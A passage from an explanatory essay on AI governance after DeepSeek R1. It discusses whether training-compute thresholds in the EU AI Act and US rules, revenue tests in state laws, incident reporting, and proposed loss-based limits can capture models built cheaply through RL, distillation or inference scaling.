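Lawmakers had dealt with this uncertainty by basing rules on the amount of computation used in training, which they could measure in advance. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and requires its developer to assess and reduce the risks. Gradient Flow's *AI Governance at the Crossroads* describes a 2023 US executive order that required companies to report on models above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1.

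R1's training compute was far below both thresholds. Pretraining V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and R1's training added roughly 5% to the chip time. The total was about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Yet R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics, and anyone could download it.

The AI Act's recitals count fine-tuning and synthetic data generation toward its compute threshold, so the common objection that thresholds count only pretraining doesn't apply to it. RL counts as well, but R1's RL used too little compute to matter for the threshold.

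Distillation exposes a wider gap, because a student model can gain much of its teacher's skill while adding almost nothing to its official compute total. R1's 800,000 fine-tuning examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens. Generating them took about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, not counting discarded attempts, or a ten-thousandth of the compute used to pretrain V3.

Training-compute thresholds don't count thinking time, because it comes after training. Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), published about three weeks after R1, examines what would follow if developers put most of their new compute into running models. A model below a threshold could become much more capable if it were given longer to think. The first human-level systems might have less impact, because each copy could cost more to run than a person's wages. Downloadable weights would also matter less, since anyone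 who had them would still need many chips to get the best results.

Ord (2025) argued in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that open weights would become less important, but this looks weak in R1's case. A 6,000-token answer from DeepSeek cost about a cent, so the price of reasoning was hardly a barrier to misuse. In the October revision, Ord wrote that open weights would become only "somewhat" less important.

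Ord also considers developers using the extra inference internally, by having a model reason at length and training the next one on the results. He finds the effects harder to predict. They could range from a revival of pretraining to models that repeatedly improve their successors. Regulators would have trouble seeing this, because a developer could use such a model internally for months before releasing anything.

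### The case for keeping a threshold

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main defence of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and shouldn't by itself decide which safeguards a developer needs. They want regulators to use it as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. A company can estimate its training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet, and outsiders can check the figure against the company's chips and electricity use.

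R1 doesn't defeat this argument, because the filter still catches the leading laboratories' largest training runs. These had already exceeded 10²⁶ operations by 2025, and their RL has grown large enough to add noticeably to the total. The filter misses followers, which can build a similar model with much less compute once better methods exist. The AI Act partly addresses this by letting the European Commission designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its abilities and number of users, although officials have to notice the model first.

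The Commission also had to decide when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for the result as a new model. Its July 2025 guidelines set an indicative limit of one third of the compute used to train the original. An outside company that turned V3-Base into R1 would have used about a twentieth, well below the limit. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, a third is as much compute as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. The limit protects small companies that adapt a model for their customers, but RL and distillation can greatly change a model's abilities with far less compute.

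### Revenue tests and incident reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a total that explicitly includes later fine-tuning and RL. Its heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Developers of covered models must report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

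New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same revenue test and a 72-hour deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

A revenue test spares universities and start-ups, and a company can't avoid it by finding a cheaper way to train. But a powerful, widely used model can bring in little revenue. In March 2025 DeepSeek calculated that billing all its traffic at R1's prices would bring in $562,027 a day, or about $205 million a year. That is well under the limit, and DeepSeek's actual income was lower because it gave much of the service away. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks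 and require another law.

Incident reports are useful in a field where forecasts fail, because nobody has to know in advance which ability will appear or how much compute it will take. But something has to go wrong first, and a company has to notice it, which is unlikely when the model is running on someone else's computer.

### A limit on loss instead of compute

Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and hold each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough to continue. Loss has an advantage over compute because a more efficient training method lowers it even when compute stays the same. Loss would therefore have reflected the strength of R1's base model, however little the model cost to train.

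In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, but pointed out that loss doesn't measure the effects of RL. A limit on loss alone would have treated GPT-4o and o3 as about equally advanced, so Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to capture what RL adds. Lorica notes that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to get more out of RL, which has alignment problems of its own. Regulators also couldn't simply compare companies' loss figures, because companies use different test texts and split words into tokens differently.
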